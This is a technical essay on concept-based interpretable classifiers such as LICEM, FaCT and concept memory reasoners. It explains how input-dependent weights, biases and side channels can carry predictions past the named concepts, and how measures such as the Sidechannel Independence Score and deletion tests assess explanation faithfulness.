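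The penalty may even be lowest for the first row. Since no score is above 1, reaching a logit of 2.0 without a bias requires absolute weights that add up to at least 2.0, and at least 2.5 with these scores. A bias of 2.0 has a penalty of 2.0, and both penalties are multiplied by the same small factor. The explanation with the lowest penalty is then the one in which the concepts contribute nothing. This applies to the penalty as De Santis and colleagues write it. If the code squares the bias, a bias of 2.0 has a penalty of 4.0 before multiplication, and the solution with the lowest total penalty puts about two thirds of the logit in the weights.

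A much larger penalty on the bias alone would not solve the problem, because an opaque classifier can use a weight of F_i(x)/c_1 for the first concept and 0 for the rest, as in the second row. The L1 penalty for these weights is 2.5, compared with 3.4 for the third row. When a logit is produced from weights, the L1 penalty is lowest if all the weight is on the concept with the highest score, whether or not that concept has anything to do with the class.

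The resulting chart is arguably worse than one with a large bias, because the second row shows the same unexplained amount as a contribution from a named concept. With a bias of 2.0, the reader can at least see that the concepts don't account for the prediction.

### Changing a score when the weights respond

With fixed weights, a small increase in c_j raises the logit by w_j times the increase. If the weights and the bias also depend on c_j, there are two more terms:

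d(logit)/dc_j = w_j + Σ_k c_k (dw_k/dc_j) + db/dc_j

These terms can reverse the meaning of a bar. Take the third row above, with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 1 and 2.4. Suppose that raising the first score by 0.01 lowers its own weight by 0.005 and the second weight by 0.02, while the bias stays the same. The derivative is then

1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.4

The chart shows a contribution of +0.8, but raising the score slightly would lower the logit.

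In LICEM, each weight depends only on its own concept's embedding. If editing c_j changes e_j but no other embedding, the other weights stay the same and the derivative is w_j + c_j (dw_j/dc_j) + db/dc_j. If the edit changes no embedding, the derivative is just w_j and the bar correctly predicts the effect.

De Santis and colleagues describe an intervention as replacing the concept predictions with the true labels, which leaves open whether the embeddings change too. In their equations, the model computes each concept's score from its embedding, so one could replace the score without changing the embedding. But they take their embedding layer from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, whose original design uses the score to mix two vectors, one for the concept being present and one for it being absent. If LICEM's code keeps this step, replacing the score also changes the embedding, and therefore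 the weight and bias.

Anyone auditing such a model needs to check in the code what else changes when they edit a concept score. In PyTorch Concepts, a library for building concept models, the class documented under *torch_concepts.nn.ConceptEmbeddingModel* predicts the task by mixing concept activations with their embeddings, so an edited score can change what the head receives. The library's *torch_concepts.nn.functional.linear_equation_eval* function takes the weights, scores and bias as separate inputs, so editing the scores there leaves the weights and bias unchanged.

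When a concept score changes, recalculating the logit with the weights and bias held fixed gives the effect on the final sum, which always matches the chart. Recomputing the weights and bias as well gives the effect on the whole model. Doing both calculations is useful because, if the results are far apart, the bars are a poor guide to how the model would respond to a different concept score.

### LICEM's accuracy on datasets with few concepts

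De Santis and colleagues' accuracy results are evidence of what a trained LICEM does. In one set of experiments, the language model Mixtral 8x7B reads each text and answers yes or no for every concept. Every classifier in the comparison uses these same answers directly as its concept scores. The decision tree in the table below uses only the scores, while LICEM also uses embeddings of the text.

| Dataset | Concepts | Possible score combinations | Classes | Decision tree | LICEM |
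|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 4 | 16 | 2 | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| CEBaB, restaurant reviews | 4 | 16 | 3 | 84.0% | 89.6% |
| TREC-50, questions | 6 | 64 | 50 | 46.8% | 80.0% |
| Banking-77, customer queries | 4 | 16 | 77 | 8.3% | 89.3% |
| CLINC-OOS, user requests | 4 | 16 | 151 | 12.5% | 76.9% |

The last two rows, for Banking-77 and CLINC-OOS, are the most informative. The Banking-77 concepts are whether a query mentions a transaction, describes a problem, refers to an account, and asks for help or clarification. The CLINC-OOS concepts are "domain mention", "intent-specific keywords", "action request" and "out-of-scope indicators". A classifier that uses only the four yes-or-no answers for its dataset can predict at most 16 classes.

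If all classes were equally common, such a classifier could reach at most 20.8% accuracy on Banking-77 and 10.6% on CLINC-OOS. The decision tree's 12.5% on CLINC-OOS exceeds that limit only because some classes are more common than others. A larger collection of trees got the best result from the scores alone on that dataset, 14.9%.

The concept scores therefore cannot explain LICEM's accuracy. LICEM must often predict different classes for texts with identical scores, and in its equation only the weights and the bias can differ between such texts. On these two datasets, the weights and the bias carry most of the information that identifies the class.

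The results don't show how that information is divided between the weights and the bias. The bias network receives all the embeddings, so it could classify the text by itself. The weights could too. If the answer to "action request" is yes for two texts, its weight could be large for booking a flight on one and for playing a song on the other. The chart would then show "action request" as the reason in both cases, although that answer doesn't help to distinguish them.

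When Mixtral answers no to all four questions, the source is certain. Every contribution is 0, and the bias alone chooses the class.

With the same scores, a concept embedding model, whose head receives the embeddings directly, reached 89.0% accuracy on Banking-77 and 76.4% on CLINC-OOS, both within half a percentage point of LICEM. LICEM's linear equation barely reduces accuracy here, as one would expect if the equation hardly restricts what the model can compute.

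The comparison doesn't establish how much LICEM relies on the concept scores. De Santis and colleagues report that its predictions respond to edited concepts, so the scores have some effect, but LICEM could still get most of its information elsewhere. This is possible even where the accuracy gap is small. On IMDb, LICEM is only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the tree, but the bias could be making the same predictions that the scores would have supported. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is meant to measure this kind of dependence directly.

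The weak results of some of the other models also call for cautious interpretation. A linear bottleneck trained on human concept labels reached only 34.6% on the drug reviews, compared with 47.2% for a decision tree, and De Santis and colleagues think the linear models fitted the data poorly. The limit of 16 combinations is stronger evidence because it applies no matter how well one trains a classifier on the scores.

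### When context changes a concept's relevance

The best argument for input-dependent weights is that context changes how much a concept matters. For example, a side effect that most similar drugs share is a weaker reason for a bad review than one that sent the patient to hospital. A fixed weight would be wrong for at least one of these cases, so the weights have to depend on some information about the text.

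But a low weight for "side effects" can have different causes that look the same on the chart. The network may have lowered the weight because the review says most other medications have the same effect. It may instead have lowered the weight to fit the enthusiastic tone of the whole review, which would make the low weight a consequence of the prediction rather than a reason for it.

One could test whether the weight of "side effects" depends only on how serious or unusual they were by changing an unrelated sentence, such as replacing "I would recommend it to anyone" with "I would not take it again". If the weight changes, it also depends on something else.

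De Santis and colleagues also asked 46 people to judge LICEM's explanations. Nearly 80% of the machine learning experts found them more plausible than the logic rules from Barbiero and colleagues' method. Participants were good at guessing the model's prediction from the chart. Neither result shows what determined the weights. When the bias is small, the bars add up to nearly the whole logit, so they tend to point to the predicted class even if a network set the weights to produce that prediction.

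### Removing the bias

A simple response to the central argument is to leave out the bias. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, do this in an image classifier called LCBM, or learnable concept-based model. It learns its own concepts without labels. For each concept, it compares the embedding e_j with a learned reference vector t_j, the prototype, to get a probability, then draws a score of 0 or 1 with that probability. The logit is

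logit_i = Σ_j φ_i(e_j) c_j

where φ_i is the network that computes the weights for class i.

This prevents information from reaching the prediction through the bias. An inactive concept also contributes nothing, whatever its embedding contains. If no concept is active, every logit is 0, so the model has no basis for choosing a class.

An opaque classifier can still act through the weights. When a concept is active, its score is 1, and the classifier can use F_i(x) as the weight. A concept that was active on every image would work exactly like an input-dependent bias. The training loss discourages this by pushing the average activation of each concept towards a chosen level, such as 20% of images. But with 30 concepts at that level, about six are active on an average image, and any of their weights can carry extra information.

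De Santis and colleagues intend the embeddings to hold more information than the scores do. In their example, the embedding for the concept "vehicle" also records colour and size. The model can then use size to tell a lorry from a car, but the chart shows only a contribution from "vehicle".

LCBM's accuracy is within about two percentage points of an ordinary network's. This is weaker evidence of a bypass than LICEM's results on CLINC-OOS, because LCBM's concept scores could in principle distinguish all the classes. De Santis and colleagues used 30 concepts on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 30 yes-or-no concepts have about a billion possible combinations.

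Editing a concept works better here than in a model that recomputes everything. De Santis and colleagues switch a concept off by setting its score to 0. No other weight depends on that concept, so the logit falls by exactly the length of its bar in the chart. They switch a concept on by setting its score to 1 and replacing its embedding with the prototype, which adds the same amount, φ_i(t_j), on every image. The intervention claim therefore holds for the active concepts in the chart, even though the no-bypass claim does not.

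### A bias that does not depend on the input

PyTorch Concepts has a layer whose bias carries no information about the input. According to the library's *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.predictors.hypernet*, the layer adds random noise to each output and draws new noise for each prediction. It learns the average and spread of this noise, which are the same for all inputs and outputs, so the average cancels out if a softmax follows.

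For each output, a network still computes the weights of all the concepts from one embedding of the input. If that embedding contains the answer, the network can produce weights that reproduce it, as long as at least one score is nonzero. The layer therefore rules out the first row of the earlier table as a way to produce different logits for different inputs, but not the other two rows.

Because of the noise, the same input gives slightly different logits each time, so the bars plus the learned average won't exactly equal the logit unless the sum also includes the recorded noise. The noise's standard deviation starts at 0.01, but training can change it. The library's documentation for the layer, *torch_concepts.nn.HyperlinearConceptEmbeddingToConcept*, describes the bias as off by default, but the function's actual default is on, so it is worth checking whether the bias is on.

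### Weights that depend only on the concepts

A more thorough remedy is to compute the weights from the concept scores themselves. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) do this with an image classifier built from layers without bias terms. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, scaled by how closely the input's direction matches the weights, so the layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. A stack of these layers has the same form, which is why they call the network dynamic-linear.

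Partway through the network, a sparse autoencoder splits the internal vector at each image position into a small number of learned features. They use dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 features and allow 8, 16 or 32 to be active at a position. The later layers receive only the vector rebuilt from these features. If U stands for all the feature activations, the logit is

logit_i = Σ_k W_ik(U) U_k

with the sum running over features and positions. Nothing about the image reaches the logit except through U, so two images with the same activations must get the same logits. This removes the condition that makes the central argument so damaging for LICEM. The network that sets the weights has no separate access to the input.

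An exact sum doesn't prove that the individual bars are right. Suppose a logit is 4 times the product of two concept scores, 0.8 and 0.5. The logit is 1.6, which can be written as a weight of 2.0 on the first concept or a weight of 3.2 on the second. Both sums are exact and use only the concept scores, but each attributes the whole logit to a different concept. Removing either concept would reduce the logit to 0. The layers of a dynamic-linear network determine one split, but the effect of removing a concept can differ from its bar, because removing it may also change the weights on the other concepts.

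Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore test the contributions by removing concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest and measuring how quickly the logit and the overall accuracy fall. Both fall faster than when they rank the concepts by other common importance measures. This is evidence for the ranking, which the exact sum did not guarantee, but it doesn't establish that each contribution has the right size.

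In one of the earlier layers they examined, deleting only a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. They traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. When they protected this set from deletion, their ranking still did better than the alternatives. A concept that is always active and has an input-dependent weight works much like an input-dependent bias, although here the weight can depend only on the other concepts. An auditor should list such concepts separately, because their presence doesn't distinguish one image from another.

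The features also have no names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied an automatic labelling method to six features from an image of basketball that the model had mistaken for volleyball, and it produced the labels "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". FaCT comes much closer than LICEM to satisfying the no-bypass claim, but the meaning of its concepts is less certain from the start.

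## Measuring how much of a prediction bypasses the concept scores

A chart with input-dependent weights can't show whether the weights are adapted to the context or encode the answer. An auditor can still measure how much the model's predictions depend on the network that produces the weights, by keeping that network's output the same for every input and checking whether the predictions change. Debot and Marra turned this idea into a score for any concept model with a side channel.

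### Running a model without its side channel

Debot and Marra divide a model into three parts. One network computes the concept scores c from the input x, another computes the side channel z, and the head turns c and z into class probabilities. The first two parts may return probabilities over several values, so in general the prediction is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

with the sum running over all values of c and z. In most of the models below, c and z have only one value per input and the sum has a single term.

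Debot and Marra call this the default mode. The bottleneck mode replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so two inputs with the same concept scores always get the same prediction, as in a plain bottleneck model. The obvious choice for p(z) is the distribution of side-channel values in the training set. When z is a vector, this would require running the head once per training example for each prediction, so they use the average vector instead.

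The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same class:

SIS = (inputs with the same class in both modes) / (all inputs)

The remaining share, 1 − SIS, estimates the bypass.

A score from a test set is only an estimate for new inputs. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance of being off by ε or more on n inputs is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Their example contains a mistake. For an observed SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but setting the bound to 0.05 gives

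ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043

so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation is less cautious but still gives about 3 points. Neither interval covers the variation between training runs, which calls for training the model several times.

### Freezing the weights and bias of a linear explanation

In a model like LICEM, the side channel is the part that sets the weights and the bias, so bottleneck mode fixes both at their averages. The values below are invented for five drug reviews. A logit above 0 means the model predicts a positive review, and the weight of "effective" is 2.0 in every review.

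| Review | Effective | Side effects | Weight of "side effects" | Bias | Logit | Logit with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −3.0 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | +0.4 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The averages are −1.6 for the weight and +0.2 for the bias. Only review B changes class, so the SIS is 80% and the bypass 20%. Freezing the bias alone would give an SIS of 100%, because B's logit would stay negative, at −0.8, and no other review's logit would change sign. Comparing the two results shows whether the bypass comes from the weights or the bias.

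Reviews A and B have the same concept scores, so bottleneck mode had to put them in the same class whatever the averages were, and one of their predictions had to change. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the SIS that doesn't depend on the choice of replacement. To calculate it, one groups the inputs by their concept scores, counts how many inputs in each group receive the model's most frequent prediction for that group, and divides the total by the number of inputs.

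On Banking-77, LICEM's four yes-or-no concepts let bottleneck mode predict only 16 of the 77 classes, which contain 20.8% of the queries if all classes are equally common. LICEM was wrong on 10.7% of the queries. Even if it assigned all of those queries to the 16 classes, its SIS could not exceed 31.5%, so at least 68.5% of its predictions depend on the side channel.

### Finding the side channel in other designs

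In a concept embedding model, the side channel is the pair of vectors for each concept, so bottleneck mode fixes both. If the head is linear, with weights v for one concept, that concept then adds

v · c⁻ + p · v · (c⁺ − c⁻)

to the logit. The concept then has a single weight, v · (c⁺ − c⁻), which it lacked in the original model. But the new model can be very different from the old one. In the earlier example, photographs A and B had swapped vectors for "yellow", so over these two photographs both vectors average to (0.5, 0.5). The weight of "yellow" would be 0, and the concept would add 0.5 to both logits instead of +1.7 and −0.7.

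In a hybrid post-hoc model, bottleneck mode replaces the second predictor's output with its average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the second predictor after freezing the rest, so removing it instead recovers the model from before it was added. On CIFAR-100, removing it lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points, so at least 16% of the predictions must change. The real share may be much higher, because some predictions may change from one wrong class to another or from wrong to right.

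Correcting concept scores would not reveal this side channel. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a second predictor of this kind slightly raised accuracy but did not significantly change how quickly corrections improved the predictions.

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) introduced CBM-AUC, whose side channel has two parts. The model computes Σ_j θ_j(x) c_j(x), as a self-explaining network does, but only some of the concepts c_j have names and labels. An auditor has to replace both the unnamed concepts and the weights θ_j(x), which a network computes for every concept, because both can carry any information about the image. On CUB, a version with 112 named and 144 unnamed concepts misclassified 17.7% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for a joint bottleneck model. With 16 unnamed concepts, the error was 18.3%.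 These figures don't separate the unnamed concepts' contribution to the improvement from that of the weights.

The Deep Concept Reasoner of Barbiero and colleagues computes a logic rule for each input. For every concept, one network predicts whether it matters for the class, and another predicts whether it should be present or absent. The rule for "banana" might leave out "soft" and require "yellow and not round". The model evaluates the rule on the concept scores, using the minimum for "and". A fruit with scores of 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "round" gets min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8 for "banana".

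Here the rule is the side channel. For the same yellow fruit, the networks can produce the rule "yellow", which is true, or "not yellow", which is false. They can also mark every concept as irrelevant, which makes the rule true for any input. Debot and Marra describe a case where five concepts are present and the rule requires all of them. A rule requiring only the first concept, or none, would have given the same answer, so a reader can't tell why the model used this one.

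The Concept Memory Reasoner (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, 2024) limits this freedom. The model learns a fixed list of rules, and a network only selects one of them for each input. People can read the whole list before they use the model and prove, for example, that it never predicts "apple" when it has detected "blue", whichever rule the network selects.

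Rule selection is still a side channel. Debot and colleagues prove that the network can produce any answer by selecting among the rules "true", "every concept is present" and "every concept is absent". It selects the first rule to answer yes, and to answer no it selects the second if any concept is missing or the third if all are present. They acknowledge that the selector is then merely "a proxy for y", and they train the model to prefer rules that resemble the examples it applies them to.

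Because the list is fixed, an auditor can evaluate every rule on an input's concept scores. If all the rules give the same answer, the selection made no difference for that input.

### What Debot and Marra measured

Debot and Marra tested concept embedding models, these two rule-based models, and two "residual models", in which the head receives the concept scores and one unnamed vector. The head is a neural network in the concept residual model and a linear layer in the linear residual model.

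Debot and Marra used two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled for attributes such as blond hair or a beard. The tasks were to predict "male", "young" and "attractive" from the other attributes, which don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the two digits, so they fully determine the sum. A model that answered "no" to each of the 19 possible sums would be right about 18 of them, so on this dataset they counted a prediction as correct only if all 19 outputs were correct, and as unchanged only if all 19 were unchanged.

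The concept scores were rounded to 0 or 1 before being passed to the head, so their decimals could not carry extra information. The experiments were repeated with three random seeds.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition when the head was a neural network that could have calculated the sum from the concepts alone. Nothing in their training favored using the concepts.

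Debot and Marra then added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = class error + α · concept error + β · D

D is the distance between the class probabilities in default mode and in bottleneck mode. With this penalty, the models with flexible heads could solve MNIST-Addition almost without using the side channel. On CelebA, a higher SIS came with somewhat lower accuracy, and β determined how much lower. The penalised models also responded more strongly to corrected concepts. Two existing methods raised the SIS of the concept residual model less than the penalty did. One sets the side channel to 0 at random during training, and the other trains the concept part of the head to predict the class by itself.

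The size of the improvement is uncertain because the replacement for z differed between the two groups of models. Debot and Marra trained a fixed replacement along with the model when they used the penalty, but used the average vector when they didn't. The head may never have received that average as input, which may be why some of the predictions changed. To check, one could freeze a model trained without the penalty and search for the fixed vector that gives it the highest SIS.

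In the most accurate version of the linear residual model on CelebA without the penalty, many of the head's largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units. With the penalty, the large weights moved to named concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, so the model lost little accuracy by relying on concepts instead.

Large weights on named concepts are weaker evidence than the SIS. An unnamed unit that ranges from −10 to 10 can change the logit by up to 6 with a weight of 0.3, while a 0-or-1 concept with a weight of 2 can change it by at most 2. The effects of many small weights on the logit can also add up.

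*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares a model whose linear head received 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units with one whose head received only the 22 concepts. On average, 4.31 of a class's five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both heads, about as many as two training runs of the concept-only model shared (4.45). But the model with the unnamed units classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for the concept-only model, although both detected the concepts about equally well. The unnamed units must therefore have affected many predictions, even though few of them had large weights.

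### Why a linear head may need a side channel

Sometimes a model needs a side channel even when its concepts contain all the necessary information. Debot and Marra's example is exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head with the logit w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b would have to meet four conditions:

| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b < 0 |
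| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights can work.

A side channel with two units can compute XOR. Let z₁ be 1 if only the first concept is present and z₂ be 1 if only the second is, and let both be 0 otherwise. The logit 4z₁ + 4z₂ − 3 is then +1 when the answer is yes and −3 when it is no. If the four cases are equally common, both units average 0.25. Bottleneck mode replaces them with these averages, so the logit is always −1 and the SIS is 50%. If the model always answers correctly, replacing the units with other constants could not raise the SIS above 75%, whatever weights the head gives the concepts, because a linear function of the concepts can match XOR in at most three of the four cases.

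A neural network head could compute XOR from the two concepts, but people could not easily read how it did so. Debot and Marra conclude that a model with a readable head has to rely more on unreadable inputs to be equally accurate on such a task. On MNIST-Addition, their linear residual model was either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

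That result depends on the form of the output as well as on the linear head. Their model gives each sum a separate yes-or-no probability. For the sum 7, the linear head would have to produce a high probability for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 but a low one for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, which is the XOR pattern again. With a softmax over the sums instead, a linear head can solve the task using only the concepts. For the sum s, each concept gets a weight of s times its digit, and the bias is −s²/2. If the digits add up to t, the logit for s is s·t − s²/2, which is highest when s = t. A softmax doesn't help with XOR, which has only two classes, because the difference between two linear logits is itself linear.

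A fixed list of rules can avoid the trade-off in principle. In bottleneck mode, Debot and Marra evaluate all the rules of a Concept Memory Reasoner and predict yes if any is true. The rules "c₁ and not c₂" and "c₂ and not c₁" then compute XOR without any selection, and the explanation is a readable rule instead of a bar chart.

In the experiments, however, the Concept Memory Reasoner failed to learn suitable rules for MNIST-Addition. Debot and Marra then took rules from a decision tree trained on the true concept labels, inserted them into the model and let it learn three more. This version had nearly perfect accuracy and SIS. The design can therefore achieve both, although the usual training did not. Debot and Marra had switched off the preference for representative rules that Debot and colleagues recommend, so the original design might have done better.

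### When the score misleads

The SIS counts only changes in the predicted class. Review A in the earlier table counts as unchanged, although its logit fell from 1.8 to 0.6 and its probability of "positive" fell from 86% to 65%. Review E also counts as unchanged, although neither concept was present and its logit came entirely from the bias. Reporting the average change in class probabilities alongside the SIS would reveal such cases.

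The score can also be 100% when the side channel contributes a lot. Suppose the logit is 2c + 2z − 2 and z is an exact copy of the concept c. In default mode the logit is +2 or −2. If z averages 0.5, the logit in bottleneck mode is +1 or −1, so the class never changes. The concept alone is enough to predict the same class, but half of the difference between the two default-mode logits comes through z.

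A dominant class inflates the SIS. If a model ignores its concepts completely, bottleneck mode predicts the same class for every input. When that class makes up 95% of the model's normal predictions, the SIS is 95%, so a score of 96% would be only slightly better than that of a model that ignores its concepts. In a yes-or-no task such as those on CelebA, the more common answer always makes up at least half of the predictions, while with 200 equally common bird species, each makes up only 0.5%. Calculating the SIS separately for each predicted class exposes the problem, because in the first example it would be 100% for the common class and 0% for the others.

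A low score can also mislead if the replacement is unlike anything in the head's training data. Side-channel vectors from other inputs are more realistic than their average, but using them can pair a sparrow's concept scores with a duck's side channel. Predicting the side-channel vector z from the concept scores would give more plausible pairs, but if a neural network makes that prediction, people can't follow how the concepts lead to the class.

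The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) might avoid this problem. It describes the concepts and the side channel with a joint Gaussian distribution, so correcting a concept also updates the side-channel variables that depend on it. The expected value of the side channel is then a linear function of the concept variables. An auditor could use that value as the replacement, and the calculation would remain linear if the head were linear.

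A model with no side channel has an SIS of 100% by construction, however bad it is. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from their language model, the concepts' share of the logits rose to 1.0 for the same reason, and they did not count that as an improvement.

### Missing information or an inflexible head

A low SIS doesn't reveal why a model depends on its side channel. The list of concepts may lack necessary information, or the head may be unable to use the information it receives, as with XOR. The completeness score, which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) proposed in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, helps to tell these apart. It is the ratio

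C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the mutual information between the class and the concepts, which is how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the class. The denominator is the reduction from knowing both the concepts and the input. If C is 1, the input adds no information about the class beyond what the concepts provide.

To estimate C, Havasi and colleagues train a small network that predicts the side channel from the concepts. They then compare how well the model predicts the true class when given this predicted side channel and when given the real one. Suppose there are four equally common classes, so the uncertainty about the class is 2 bits. If 0.2 bits remain with the real side channel and 1.1 bits with the predicted one, C is (2 − 1.1) / (2 − 0.2) = 0.5.

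Havasi and colleagues tested the score on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early-warning score, from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". C rose to 1 on both datasets as they trained models with more groups of concepts. On the bird photographs, it reached 1 even though adding more concepts still improved predictions made from the true concept labels. They explain that some photographs don't show a labelled feature, such as the colour of the belly. The label helps to identify the bird, but the model can't get this information from the photograph.

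In the XOR example, C is 1 because the two concepts determine both side-channel units exactly, yet the SIS is only 50%. This contradicts Havasi and colleagues' suggestion that C also shows how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra argue that such reliance matters even when C is 1, because a reader can't tell what an unnamed unit stands for. The remedy for a low C is to add concepts, but a more flexible head or a penalty on the side channel is more likely to help when C is high and the SIS is low.

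Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, so accurate models need some information from outside them. This information is "benign" if it supplies what the concepts lack and if correcting a concept still has its proper effect. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a side channel is no special obstacle to explanation, because when concepts are missing, models without one can't fully explain their predictions either.

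The last point seems wrong if an explanation is supposed to describe the model's computation. If a plain linear bottleneck misidentifies half the birds, its chart still accounts for the whole logit, so the concepts explain the model's answer even when they don't explain the correct species. A hybrid model may be the better classifier, and its bars for named concepts may be accurate, but its users also need to know how many of its predictions would change without the side channel.

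## Testing contributions by deletion, intervention and reconstruction

The bypass is a single figure for a whole model, so it doesn't show whether the bars in a particular chart have the right lengths, or even the right order. Researchers can test the bars by deleting concepts, by trying to rebuild the model's output from the chart alone, or by correcting concept scores to see how the prediction changes. Some instead ask people or other models to rate the explanations.

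### Deleting the concepts with the longest bars

If a chart shows the concepts that decided a prediction, the model should still make that prediction when only those concepts are kept, and should stop making it when they are removed. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction is preserved when only the top concepts remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it weakens without them.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on a classifier built on CLIP. One layer scores each image on a list of concepts, and another scores each class name on the same list. The model sets negative scores to 0, multiplies the image's score by the class's score for each concept, then scales the five largest products and adds them up. The class scores therefore act as weights that are the same for every image.

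For each image, they kept or removed the k concepts with the largest contributions. As a control, they did the same with k concepts drawn at random from those with a positive contribution. Without deletion, the model's accuracy was 81.7% on ImageNet and 76.5% on CUB.

| Dataset | k | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
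| ImageNet | 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| CUB | 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| CUB | 2 | 62.3% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 41.2% |
| CUB | 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| CUB | 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

Only about ten concepts contribute to a typical prediction, so a random draw often includes some of the top ones. This makes the control harder to beat, but the ranking by contribution still did better in every row.

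However, keeping only the top five concepts is a weak test. Each class's logit includes only its five largest contributions, so keeping the predicted class's top five leaves its logit unchanged, and removing the other concepts cannot raise any other class's logit. Apart from effects of rescaling, the prediction must therefore stay the same whatever the concepts mean.

Accuracy also depends on whether the original prediction was correct, not only on whether it changed. Counting unchanged predictions would measure only the change, and it would cover the 18% of ImageNet photographs that the model had misclassified.

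### When a deletion test can't fail

Some deletion tests record the drop in the class's logit instead of the drop in accuracy. In a model with a fixed linear head, setting a concept's score to 0 lowers the logit by exactly the length of the concept's bar. Every model of this kind therefore passes, including one whose concept scores are projections onto random directions. Swapping the names "red head" and "long tail" in the woodpecker chart wouldn't change any number in the test. The test can catch a programming mistake, such as a chart that uses probabilities where the head uses concept logits, but it can't show that the concepts mean anything. The random control of Shi and colleagues draws from the model's own concepts, so it tests how they are ranked but not whether their names are right.

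Checking the predicted class is less straightforward, because deleting a concept changes the other classes' logits too. In an earlier example, "black eye" contributed 2.7 to class A and 3.6 to class B, and A won by 3.0 to 2.7. Deleting "black eye" leaves A at 0.3 and B at −0.9, so A's probability rises from 57% to 77%, even though "black eye" had A's longest bar. The bar correctly showed the contribution to A's logit, but it was a poor guide to the choice between A and B. Deleting concepts in order of their contributions to the difference between the two logits is therefore better.

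With input-dependent weights, the outcome depends on what the model recalculates. Suppose a model reads a drug review that mentions two weeks of stomach cramps, and a tester sets "side effects" to 0. The figures are invented:

| | Effective | Side effects | Bias | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | +2.0 | −3.0 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| weights and bias held fixed | +2.0 | 0 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
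| weights and bias recomputed | +2.0 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

If the weights and bias are held fixed, the edit raises the logit by 3.0, the length of the bar, just as with a fixed linear head. In the last row, the network recomputes them after the edit and produces a much lower bias, perhaps because the other embeddings still encode the description of the cramps. The logit then rises by only 0.6, and the review is still classified as negative. Only the recomputed version tests how the whole model behaves, so reports of deletion tests should state which version they used. Even in the recomputed version, a match with the bar doesn't rule out a bypass, because the network may have set the weight to fit an answer it had already computed from the text.

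### Baselines and unrealistic internal states

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as unreliable, partly because it is unclear how to delete a concept. Setting a concept's score to 0 may not remove it, since in some models a score of 0 means an average amount of the concept. It may also affect other concepts.

Deleting a concept from a network's internal vector raises a similar problem. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, look for the smallest change to the vector h that brings the concept's activation to 0. If the activation is the product of h with a concept vector v, the solution is to subtract the part of h that lies along v:

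h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

This also changes the score of every other concept whose vector isn't perpendicular to v. Suppose the vectors for "black throat" and "black crown" have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8. If both concepts score 0.9, deleting the throat lowers the crown's score to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the change in the output reflects the loss of both. Averaging the output over plausible values of the deleted concept would be more accurate, but Kumar and Ahuja point out that this takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

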